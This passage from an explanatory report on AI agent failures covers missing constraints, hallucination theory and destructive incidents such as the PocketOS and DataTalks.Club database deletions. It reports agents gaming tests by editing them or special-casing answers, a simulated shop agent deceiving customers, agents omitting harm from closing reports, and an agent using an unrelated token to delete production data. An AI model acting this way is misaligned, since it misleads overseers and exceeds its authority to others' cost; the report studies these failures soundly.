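Unclear goals mostly led to unfinished work, which a requester is likely to notice. Missing constraints are more dangerous. When constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but they almost always did something that the full version of the task prohibited.

The last row shows that the agents rarely worked out the limits for themselves, but its zero doesn't mean they disobeyed anyone. Huang and colleagues graded them against constraints that nobody had told them about. The tasks also included tools that reached protected information or acted outside the intended limits, which gave the agents more opportunities to go wrong than they might have had elsewhere.

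Asking questions would have helped least when the constraints were missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs, so the last column estimates the effect of answers by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The estimate raises success by 24 percentage points when the goal is missing and by about 3 when the constraints are missing. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but if it can finish the job, it may see no reason to check whether it is allowed to.

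How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. In the incomplete versions, agents running in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Product builders therefore have some control over this behaviour even when they can't retrain the model.

### Requirements that agents overlook

An agent can leave work unfinished even when the request is clear and complete. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), Zeng, Li and colleagues gave agents requirements documents for 50 software projects and had them build each project from scratch. The best setup, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 53.5% of the requirements.

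Zeng and colleagues then traced 1,000 unmet requirements to their causes. A model suggested a cause for each one, and people refined its suggestions. The agents had entirely overlooked 27.9% of these unmet requirements while planning, and had misread or oversimplified another 22.2%. The agents clearly failed to meet about 37% of all requirements, so they entirely overlooked roughly a tenth of the total.

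These requirements were in writing, so the objective wasn't vague. The fault lay in the model or in how the builders had organised the work. The organisation seems to matter, because when they added a design agent that wrote a plan for the programming agent to follow, the share of requirements met fell to 32.8% with the same model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the programming agent trusted the plan over the original document. If so, it was working from a worse objective than the one the system had been given.

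### Tests that contradict the specification

Programmers use automated tests to check whether code works, but the tests can be wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took short programming problems from one benchmark and bugs in larger projects from another, then had a model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In some tasks, the model changed one expected answer, so a function that should return 2 might have to return 3 to pass. In others, it kept the correct test and added a contradictory one.

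An agent can pass these tests only by violating the specification, so its pass rate shows how often it cheats. GPT-5 was told to stop and report flawed tests, but it still cheated on 76% of the larger tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9% of the short problems with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required.

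The tests are a misspecified measure, and the agents often tried to pass them even though the specification described what the requester wanted. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated as much as 92% of the time when the instructions were worded loosely and 1% of the time with the strictest wording. Removing the words "pass all tests" wasn't enough. GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, still cheated more than 85% of the time, perhaps because the reports of failed tests they kept receiving served as an objective. It helped to tell the agents explicitly to stop if they found a conflict and explain what was wrong with the tests.

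The strict instructions helped much less on the larger projects, where they reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agents end the task by flagging it for a person worked better. With that option, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These are 2025 models, so the exact rates are out of date, but the option probably still helps, because an agent that can only submit or try again has no acceptable way to deal with an impossible task.

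### Two vending businesses

Running a shop tests an objective over a longer period. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent, called Claudius, had to make a profit by stocking "popular products", according to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

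The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the agent to run a vending business, and attributed the failures partly to the set-up and partly to the model.

A strong default towards pleasing whoever was talking to the model is a more plausible explanation for the tungsten cubes than the profit objective, since selling below cost loses money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* similarly concludes that agents without strict guidelines are often too friendly and lack business sense. Claudius had instructions to make money but behaved rather like the refund agent that had to keep customers happy.

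In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of a second phase of the shop experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, added new tools and expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reported that the business had become profitable, but that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors. Because the models, tools and locations all changed, the improvement can't be credited to better models alone. The legal errors also illustrate how incomplete "make a profit" is as an objective, since any owner would want the shop to obey the law even if they hadn't written that down.

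Claudius gave away money to please people, but a model in Andon Labs' simulated vending business had the opposite problem. It was instructed to maximise its balance, and it misled customers and suppliers to do so. This closely fits the cloud-bill example, because deception could raise the balance and the measure gave honesty no value of its own.

A real owner would eventually lose customers and perhaps face lawsuits over such conduct, but a simulation may leave out these consequences. A model might also behave differently if it detects that the customers are imaginary. The result is therefore better evidence of what a bare instruction to maximise can encourage than of how often a shop agent would cheat real people.

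### Can better models work out what people meant?

One might object that these problems will fade as models improve. A good employee told to "cut our cloud bill" wouldn't delete the backups, and a good enough model shouldn't either. On this view, an instruction is only evidence of what somebody wants, an idea expressed in the title of *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026).

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on writing complete plans for long tasks. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 misunderstood the basic goal in about 1% of cases or fewer, while the weakest model did so in 7.8%.

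Agents also need to recognize when missing information makes a task impossible. GPT-5 declined such tasks in 40% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 65%. *AM-Bench* also found that newer models can handle incomplete instructions poorly. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth when instructions were incomplete. Giving the models credit for their questions didn't change the average ranking.

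The objection also fails to distinguish choices from facts. A better model can find a missing fact or make a good guess at it. But if the shop's owner has never decided how much to spend on customers who change their minds, there is no decision for the model to discover. It can predict what she would choose, perhaps very accurately, but the money is hers and she may want to decide for herself. Inference is a good way to fill the many small gaps in any request, but a poor substitute for permission when the action is expensive, affects other people or is hard to undo.

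Asking has a cost too, and an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work. A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times L > k$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it is, and $k$ is the cost of the question. Suppose answering takes £2 of a shop worker's time and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong. A mistaken £5 voucher has an expected cost of 50p, so the agent should go ahead. A mistaken £90 refund has an expected cost of £9, so it should ask. The rule is incomplete because it gives no weight to the owner's wish to decide for herself, and agents may estimate $p$ badly.

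*HiL-Bench* penalises both silence and excessive questions. Its score, Ask-F1, combines precision $P$, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software work, gives a score of 14.5% to an agent that resolves four out of five gaps but asks 50 questions to do so, only 8% of them relevant. It adds that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because the answers fill the context with material the agent can't use.

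Agents can burden users less by asking better questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with about four questions per task instead of six, because it searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding each useful question and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a field it hadn't trained on.

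Requesters can avoid some of these questions by stating the limits first. Huang and colleagues recommend this because agents rarely ask about constraints. The refund agent's objective, "keep customers happy", becomes much safer if the requester sets a spending limit for goods that arrived in working order, restricts the agent to the order in the customer's message, and tells it to ask a member of staff about anything else.

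## Confident factual errors

A confident factual error is a false statement or assumption that a model makes without any sign of doubt. An agent deciding whether to ask a question needs to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong. If the model treats the guess as fact, the agent goes ahead without asking.

Confident factual errors are usually called "hallucinations", which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements generated by language models. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that not everyone agrees on what the word covers. OpenAI's definition is too narrow for agents, which can act on a falsehood without writing it down. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a "functional hallucination"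 as an action that looks well formed but is wrong, such as a tool call with a made-up value.

### Facts, systems and the agent's own work

An invented fact is a false claim about the world outside the agent, so anyone who doubts it can look it up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

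An agent can also be wrong about the state of the system it is working on. In an example from Wang, Bai and colleagues' study of failures on long tasks, a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent carries on as if the command had worked. The agent can correct this belief only by inspecting the system, and it has to inspect it again after anything changes.

The third kind of error is a false report of the agent's own work, such as a claim that it ran tests it never ran or finished a job it didn't finish. Wang and colleagues found that in the rebuilt incidents of the ROGUE-AI catalogue, GPT-5.6-luna omitted or denied the harm in its closing message in 18 of 49 harmful sessions. Such errors delay discovery of the problem because the user may read only the closing message.

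### Errors, bluffs and lies

A false report can be an error or a lie. Lying means saying something you believe is false to make someone else believe it. Suppose a coding agent reports that all 12 tests passed when three failed. If the harness cut off the test output before the failures, the agent made an error. If the failures are in its context and its written reasoning includes a plan to leave them out, deception is the better explanation.

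Poor judgement can also produce a false report. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which ten leading agents couldn't reliably identify which of several attempts had solved a task. An agent with that weakness will sometimes mistakenly report success.

Bluffing falls between error and deception. A student who guesses confidently on an exam doesn't know that her answer is wrong, but she misrepresents how sure she is. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to such students. Better information can correct an error, but the comparison suggests that a bluffer also needs a reason to admit uncertainty.

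Replit's agent falsely claimed that nobody could restore the deleted database. Replit attributed the error to a lack of information. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a spokesperson said that the agent had "hallucinated" and that the company now makes it search the documentation.

### Why training produces errors

Kalai and his colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published their account in September 2025. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), followed in April 2026. The account begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text.

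A model can learn patterns in its training text, such as spelling, from enough examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help a model predict another. A model trained to imitate text will still complete "her birthday is" with a date, because that is how such sentences normally continue. If the model is guessing, the date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

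Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the production of statements with the easier job of sorting them. They imagine an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the probability that the model gives each statement to label it valid or not. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it mislabels in the sorting job ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The symbols $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly calibrated the model is.

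When a well-calibrated model is 75% confident, it is right about 75% of the time. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, so $\delta$ is usually small. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is also small for birthdays because wrong dates far outnumber right ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones mislabels about half of the mix, so nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

For facts without a pattern, the proof implies that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimator that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of further draws are likely to be items that the sample missed.

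The result holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods and plenty of admissions of ignorance, but it doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes an error. However, it imitates human text very poorly, and pretraining rewards imitation.

The one-off rule doesn't explain why models are notorious for inventing references. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on web pages and in other people's references, so by that rule models should rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database. That is plausible, but if so, the number of times a fact appears can't by itself predict whether a model will get it right.

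### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. A guessed birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

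They propose a different rule. The question tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect a score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 version prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula, and the 2026 version has 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 70%, it can expect $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should decline.

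The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row below applies the penalty of 3 to those results.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

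The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than the newer one but makes nearly three times as many mistakes. When mistakes are penalized, it scores much lower. Both penalized scores are below zero, so a program that declined every question would score higher than either model. The comparison is a little unfair because neither model was told that mistakes would be penalized.

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but all four still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9.

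The team also tried a simple safeguard, without stating a rule, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, calculated by subtraction from the published scores, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. All four models made fewer mistakes, but their accuracy dropped by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who competes on accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

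### What the account leaves open

These experiments show that right-or-wrong grading favours a model that guesses, but not how much of any model's overconfidence came from such grading. Measuring that would require training two copies of a model under different scoring rules. The explanation is still good, because developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model.

A more basic objection concerns what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The later account avoids this problem by taking the division into valid and erroneous statements as given.

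That works for birthdays, which don't change, but an agent's beliefs are often about things that do. Whether the shop has already refunded order 1182 depends on what a database contains at a particular moment. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover errors that depend on information outside the prompt and the response. Their account therefore explains a support bot's invented login policy better than an agent's mistake about which database it is connected to.

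Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object that treating hallucination as factual error misses text that passes an accuracy check but still misleads. They are concerned with people who read what a model writes. An agent's report could mislead in this way if it truthfully listed nine completed steps and left out the tenth.

The proposed scoring rule also relies on prompts that state a confidence threshold, and Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state one when they ask a question. A model might learn to decline to answer when a prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't.

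Evidence on 2026 models is thinner. Live in the Future, a secondary website, lists results from the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36%. The same page lists the three models within three points of each other on an index of general ability.

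If those figures are right, greater ability doesn't automatically make a model more likely to decline a question. OpenAI's possible explanation is that a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. However, the benchmark measures only what the models did. A model that answers everything may still contain usable information about which answers are unreliable, and a harness could use it by asking each question twice.

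### From a false belief to a payment

Suppose the household-goods shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its refund agent uses a 60-day period. A customer asks to return a £40 kettle that she bought 45 days ago. The agent looks up the purchase date and correctly works out that 45 is less than 60. It requests the refund, the request passes the £100 check, and the harness pays the customer.

The mistake is hard to see because every step after the false belief is sound. The log contains a correct date, a correct subtraction and a permitted payment. An investigator would have to find out where the 60 came from. If the shop's policy was in the context and read "30 days", the model misread or ignored it. If the policy was absent, the model supplied a common figure. If the shop had loaded an old policy that read "60 days", the model was right to rely on it and the shop should correct the document.

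The earlier rule for when to ask a question also sets a confidence threshold. If asking a staff member costs £2, the agent should pay out £40 without asking only if it is more than 95% sure the payment is correct.

Such a threshold helps only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. If it is wrongly 99% sure that the return period is 60 days, it will still pay the refund. Requiring the agent to look up the return period before every refund is safer because the check doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

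Agents in the ROGUE-AI rebuilds seldom showed doubt before taking a harmful step. Wang and colleagues had a model read the records of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool had returned evidence of the hazard before the harmful step. The agent did not name the hazard in its own text before acting in any of those sessions, and in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

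### A login policy and a folder of placeholders

In April 2025, the AI support bot for Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, told customers that a subscription covered only one device. The company had no such policy. Customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, according to the AI Incident Database.

The bot didn't need access to anyone's account to cause this damage. It invented a fact, much as Air Canada's chatbot had misstated the airline's refund rules, and the damage came from how customers reacted. Access to the company's policies might not have prevented the error, because policies rarely list the rules a company doesn't have. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

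In 2026, a user reported that Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a person's computer, had destroyed documents while reorganising them. Apple's iCloud service had moved the contents off the computer and left empty placeholders. The agent copied the placeholders as if they were the full documents, then deleted the originals.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both agents lost the files in all three sessions but lost none in the controls. The same two products caused no harm in nine other rebuilt incidents, including the Replit deletion.

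The difference seems to be that the placeholders passed the user's own check, so the agents had some reason to think the files were safe. A check can leave a false belief uncorrected if it tests the wrong thing, and comparing a copy with an empty placeholder shows only that the two match. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not delete the files, so better models can avoid this mistake.

### Fifty steps at 99%

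The Cowork agent needed only one false belief to lose the files, but longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability $q$, and all $n$ steps have to succeed, the chance of finishing is

$$P = q^n$$

With $q = 0.99$ and 50 steps, $P$ is about 0.61, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail nearly four tasks in ten. With 100 steps, it would fail more than six in ten. To finish 95% of 50-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

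This arithmetic is popular and useful as a warning, but it assumes that every step is equally risky, that one mistake doesn't affect the next, and that mistakes can't be corrected. Agents often violate all three assumptions.

Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, which they lengthened in a controlled way. They attribute the sharp drop in success on longer tasks partly to compounding, where the success rates of the individual steps multiply. Compounding alone doesn't explain one of their examples, in which an agent that reliably moves a single coloured cube may fail completely when the task needs three steps in a row. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, the agent would still complete 86% of such tasks. Planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of failures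 as tasks grew, which suggests that longer tasks bring different difficulties as well as more steps.

An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it can recover from its mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches four out of five in time, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage. Its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90%.

Mistakes that the agent doesn't catch stay in the context, where later steps may rely on them. Wang, Bai and colleagues call this type of failure "history error accumulation". It can't reduce the number of flawless runs, because it starts only after a first mistake, but it makes flawed runs much harder to rescue.

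Albayaydh and colleagues describe two 2025 experiments that fit this pattern. Web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks, but less than 10% when the same tasks appeared within a long history, even though the context still contained the information they needed. They lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. Coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed. Neither result separates the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length, which would require comparing histories of equal length with and without mistakes.

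The formula also treats mistakes as random. Of the 208 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues replayed from just before the harmful step, only 14 were rare slips. In most of the others, the model tended to repeat the harmful step. These sessions came from known traps, so they probably overstate how repeatable ordinary mistakes are. Still, an agent with an average error rate of 1% may fail nearly every time in a few situations. Running the task again won't help in those situations, and a short task that includes one is riskier than a long task that doesn't.

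### Why a catalogue finds so few fabrications

Wang and colleagues name fabrication as the root cause of only 6 of their 199 eligible incidents, compared with 25 for a wrong target. The low count for fabrication is puzzling if confident errors matter this much.

Much of this comes from how the categories are defined. A false belief counts as fabrication if the agent states it and a person relies on it. If the agent instead acts on the belief, the incident is usually named after the action.

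The labellers' preference for the cause closest to the agent's decision reinforces this. If an agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and deletes it, the label is "wrong target", even though the false belief came first. The label can also depend heavily on what the agent says, as in the 60-day refund case. If the agent tells staff that the shop allows refunds for 60 days and they pay because of this, the cause is fabrication. If the agent makes the payment itself without mentioning the period, the labellers might well choose "unchecked authority" instead.

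Each incident also gets only one root cause. Wang, Bai and colleagues let a single failed run count as a false assumption, a forgotten constraint and an accumulation of errors at the same time. A catalogue that allowed this would probably list many more false assumptions for the same incidents.

The entry rule requires an agent to have taken an action through a tool, so it normally excludes chatbots that only misinform people. The figure of six in 199 therefore can't be used to estimate how often models state falsehoods.

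Several of the best-known cases of an agent acting on the wrong target do seem to rest on a false assumption. Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community, with a command that destroys everything listed in a state file. In the reconstruction of the incident, that file is out of date. In another case, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet gave a stranger tokens that Wang and colleagues value at $441,000. The hazard was an amount in the wrong unit. None of the five current models repeated the transfer in the main runs, though the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B did.

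The catalogue doesn't label the belief behind an action, so it can't show how many of the 25 cases began with a false belief. Some probably didn't. In 42 of the 208 harmful sessions, the model took the harmful step even though it could see a warning about the hazard.

Knowing the relevant fact didn't always prevent harm either. In a set of replications that models had often failed, Wang and colleagues added a note to each tool result. When the note included only the fact behind the hazard, models still caused harm in 58% to 82% of sessions. When it also included the consequence, such as that running the tests would drop the live database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%. Some of these agents may have been right about the system but failed to work out what that meant for their next step.

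## Tool access and consequential actions

An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy may destroy a company's records if it can delete data, but does no damage if it can only read them. How much damage an error does therefore depends on the agent's tools and credentials as well as on its model.

A tool call is consequential if it can cause a loss that is hard to repair. Four properties matter. Reach is how much one call can change, from a single order to a whole database. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and how much work or money that would take. Speed matters because a person can stop a change only if they notice it before it takes effect. The last property is the effect on third parties, who may not know that the agent exists.

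The refund agent's lookups change nothing. Each email it sends reaches one person, but nobody can recall it. A refund leaves the shop's account quickly, and the shop may need the customer's cooperation to get it back. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own control are harder to undo.

Read-only access can also do harm. If the agent looks up the wrong order and puts another customer's address in its reply, the shop can't undo the disclosure once the reply is sent.

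### Capability, permission and authority

Capability is what the agent could do with its tools if none of its requests were blocked. Permission is what its credentials technically allow. Authority is what someone entitled to decide has approved.

The refund tool can request any amount, and the shop's payment key may permit it, but the shop has authorised refunds only for damaged or missing goods. The payment company checks the key but cannot know what the shop intended, so it processes a payment outside the agent's authority like any other.

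Coding agents usually have much wider capabilities, because a tool that runs commands can run almost any command a programmer could type. Their credentials are therefore often the main limit on the damage they can do.

An agent's authority is also harder to determine than its permissions. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that people authorise a task in ordinary language, while software allows or refuses single operations, and the harm comes from the outcome. Someone could approve 47 operations in a row without agreeing to the result.

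The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and pay refunds, but not to delete orders or change prices. If its credentials don't cover deletion, the database rejects any delete request, whatever the model has written.

Least privilege is easy to undermine by accident. An API token is a string of characters that works like a key, since anyone who sends it with a request gets its permissions. A coding agent that can read files and run commands can also read a token in a file and use it. If the agent's owner gave it the permissions $P_0$, and it can read $k$ other credentials with permissions $P_1$ to $P_k$, its effective permissions are

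$$P = P_0 \cup P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_k$$

The symbol $\cup$ means that the sets are combined, so a single forgotten token with full access gives the agent full access, however carefully the owner chose $P_0$. The owner may not notice, because the agent's own settings look the same.

### The price of write access

A simple formula gives the expected harm from an agent's mistakes:

$$H = N \times e \times L \times u$$

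Here $N$ is the number of tool calls, $e$ is the share that are wrong, $L$ is the average loss from a wrong call, and $u$ is the share of that loss that nobody can undo. The table applies the formula to two versions of the refund agent, using invented figures. One version can only look up orders and advise staff, while the other can also pay refunds.

| | Read-only agent | Agent that can pay |
|---|---|---|
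| Calls per month ($N$) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Error rate ($e$) | 1% | 1% |
| Average loss per error ($L$) | £5 | £50 |
| Share nobody can undo ($u$) | 10% | 60% |
| Expected harm per month ($H$) | £10 | £600 |

Both versions use the same model and make 20 mistakes a month, but the one that can pay causes 60 times as much harm. To reduce its harm to £10 by improving the model alone, the builder would need a model that made only one mistake in 6,000 calls.

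Averages can hide rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose the builder leaves out the £100 limit and the refund tool expects pounds. The model, which has seen many payment services that use pence, writes "4000" for a £40 kettle. The customer receives £4,000, which is £3,960 too much. If the shop makes 1,000 refunds a month, this happens once in 1,000 refunds, and the shop recovers half of the excess, the expected harm is £1,980 a month, more than three times the harm from all 20 ordinary mistakes.

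The model may also make the same mistake on every refund if the tool's description doesn't name the unit. If it refunded £4,000 instead of £40 once a minute, the shop would overpay by £237,600 in an hour, provided its account held that much. An employee who made this mistake would probably work more slowly, and might well hesitate before refunding £4,000 for a kettle.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a company that runs applications for software developers, hosted the database.

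In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

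Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he says he didn't know it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds with a single request, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

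Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms most of this. He says the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. A deletion through Railway's dashboard would have been delayed 48 hours, but the agent's request went through an older route that deleted the volume at once.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict them by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

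Crane may still be right that he couldn't get the restriction he needed most, a token that could change domains but not delete volumes. Abdelwahab lists no such token. A token for managing a live product's domains probably has to work in production, so a project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not this database.

Neither account explains how the agent came to send the production volume's identifier. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this is weak evidence because the model wrote it after the event.

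### Conflicting reports about the task and the data

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task differently. It reports that the agent was carrying out "infrastructure optimisation" and misread a command to clean up unused resources. Business Today attributes this to Crane, but his post contains neither detail, and Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. A clean-up command would have given the agent authority to delete something, so its fault would have been choosing the wrong target. On Crane's account, it had no authority to delete anything.

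Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* describes a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine reports that the company couldn't fully recover the last few months of data. Both accounts match Crane's first post, written when he had only the three-month-old backup. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, so the reports of permanent loss are probably out of date.

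OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a "30-hour outage", which also looks like a misreading. Crane had been waiting more than 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the old backup, and his customers were working again, with gaps in their data.

Abdelwahab doesn't say outright which copy Railway used for the recovery. He writes that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway separately keeps copies at another site in case of disasters. Crane couldn't reach any recent copy himself, so the recovery depended on Railway.

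Getting the data back didn't give the rental firms their Saturday back. The earlier formula would count this deletion as almost harmless, because $u$ turned out to be close to zero. A better version adds the average cost of disruption and repair, $D$:

$$H = N \times e \times (L \times u + D)$$

At PocketOS, much of $D$ fell on the rental firms, third parties that had no say in how PocketOS stored its tokens or whether it used an agent.

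### A command that its owner allowed

In the DataTalks.Club deletion two months earlier, by contrast, the owner and founder, Alexey Grigorev, let the destructive command run. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and lists the ones it manages in a state file.

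The agent advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as if they didn't exist and began creating them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

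Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across so that it could compare the two sets. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked this file and replaced the current one with it. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in the state file, as a cleaner option than deleting items one by one. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run. The state file now listed the live course platform, so the command destroyed the platform along with two and a half years of students' work.

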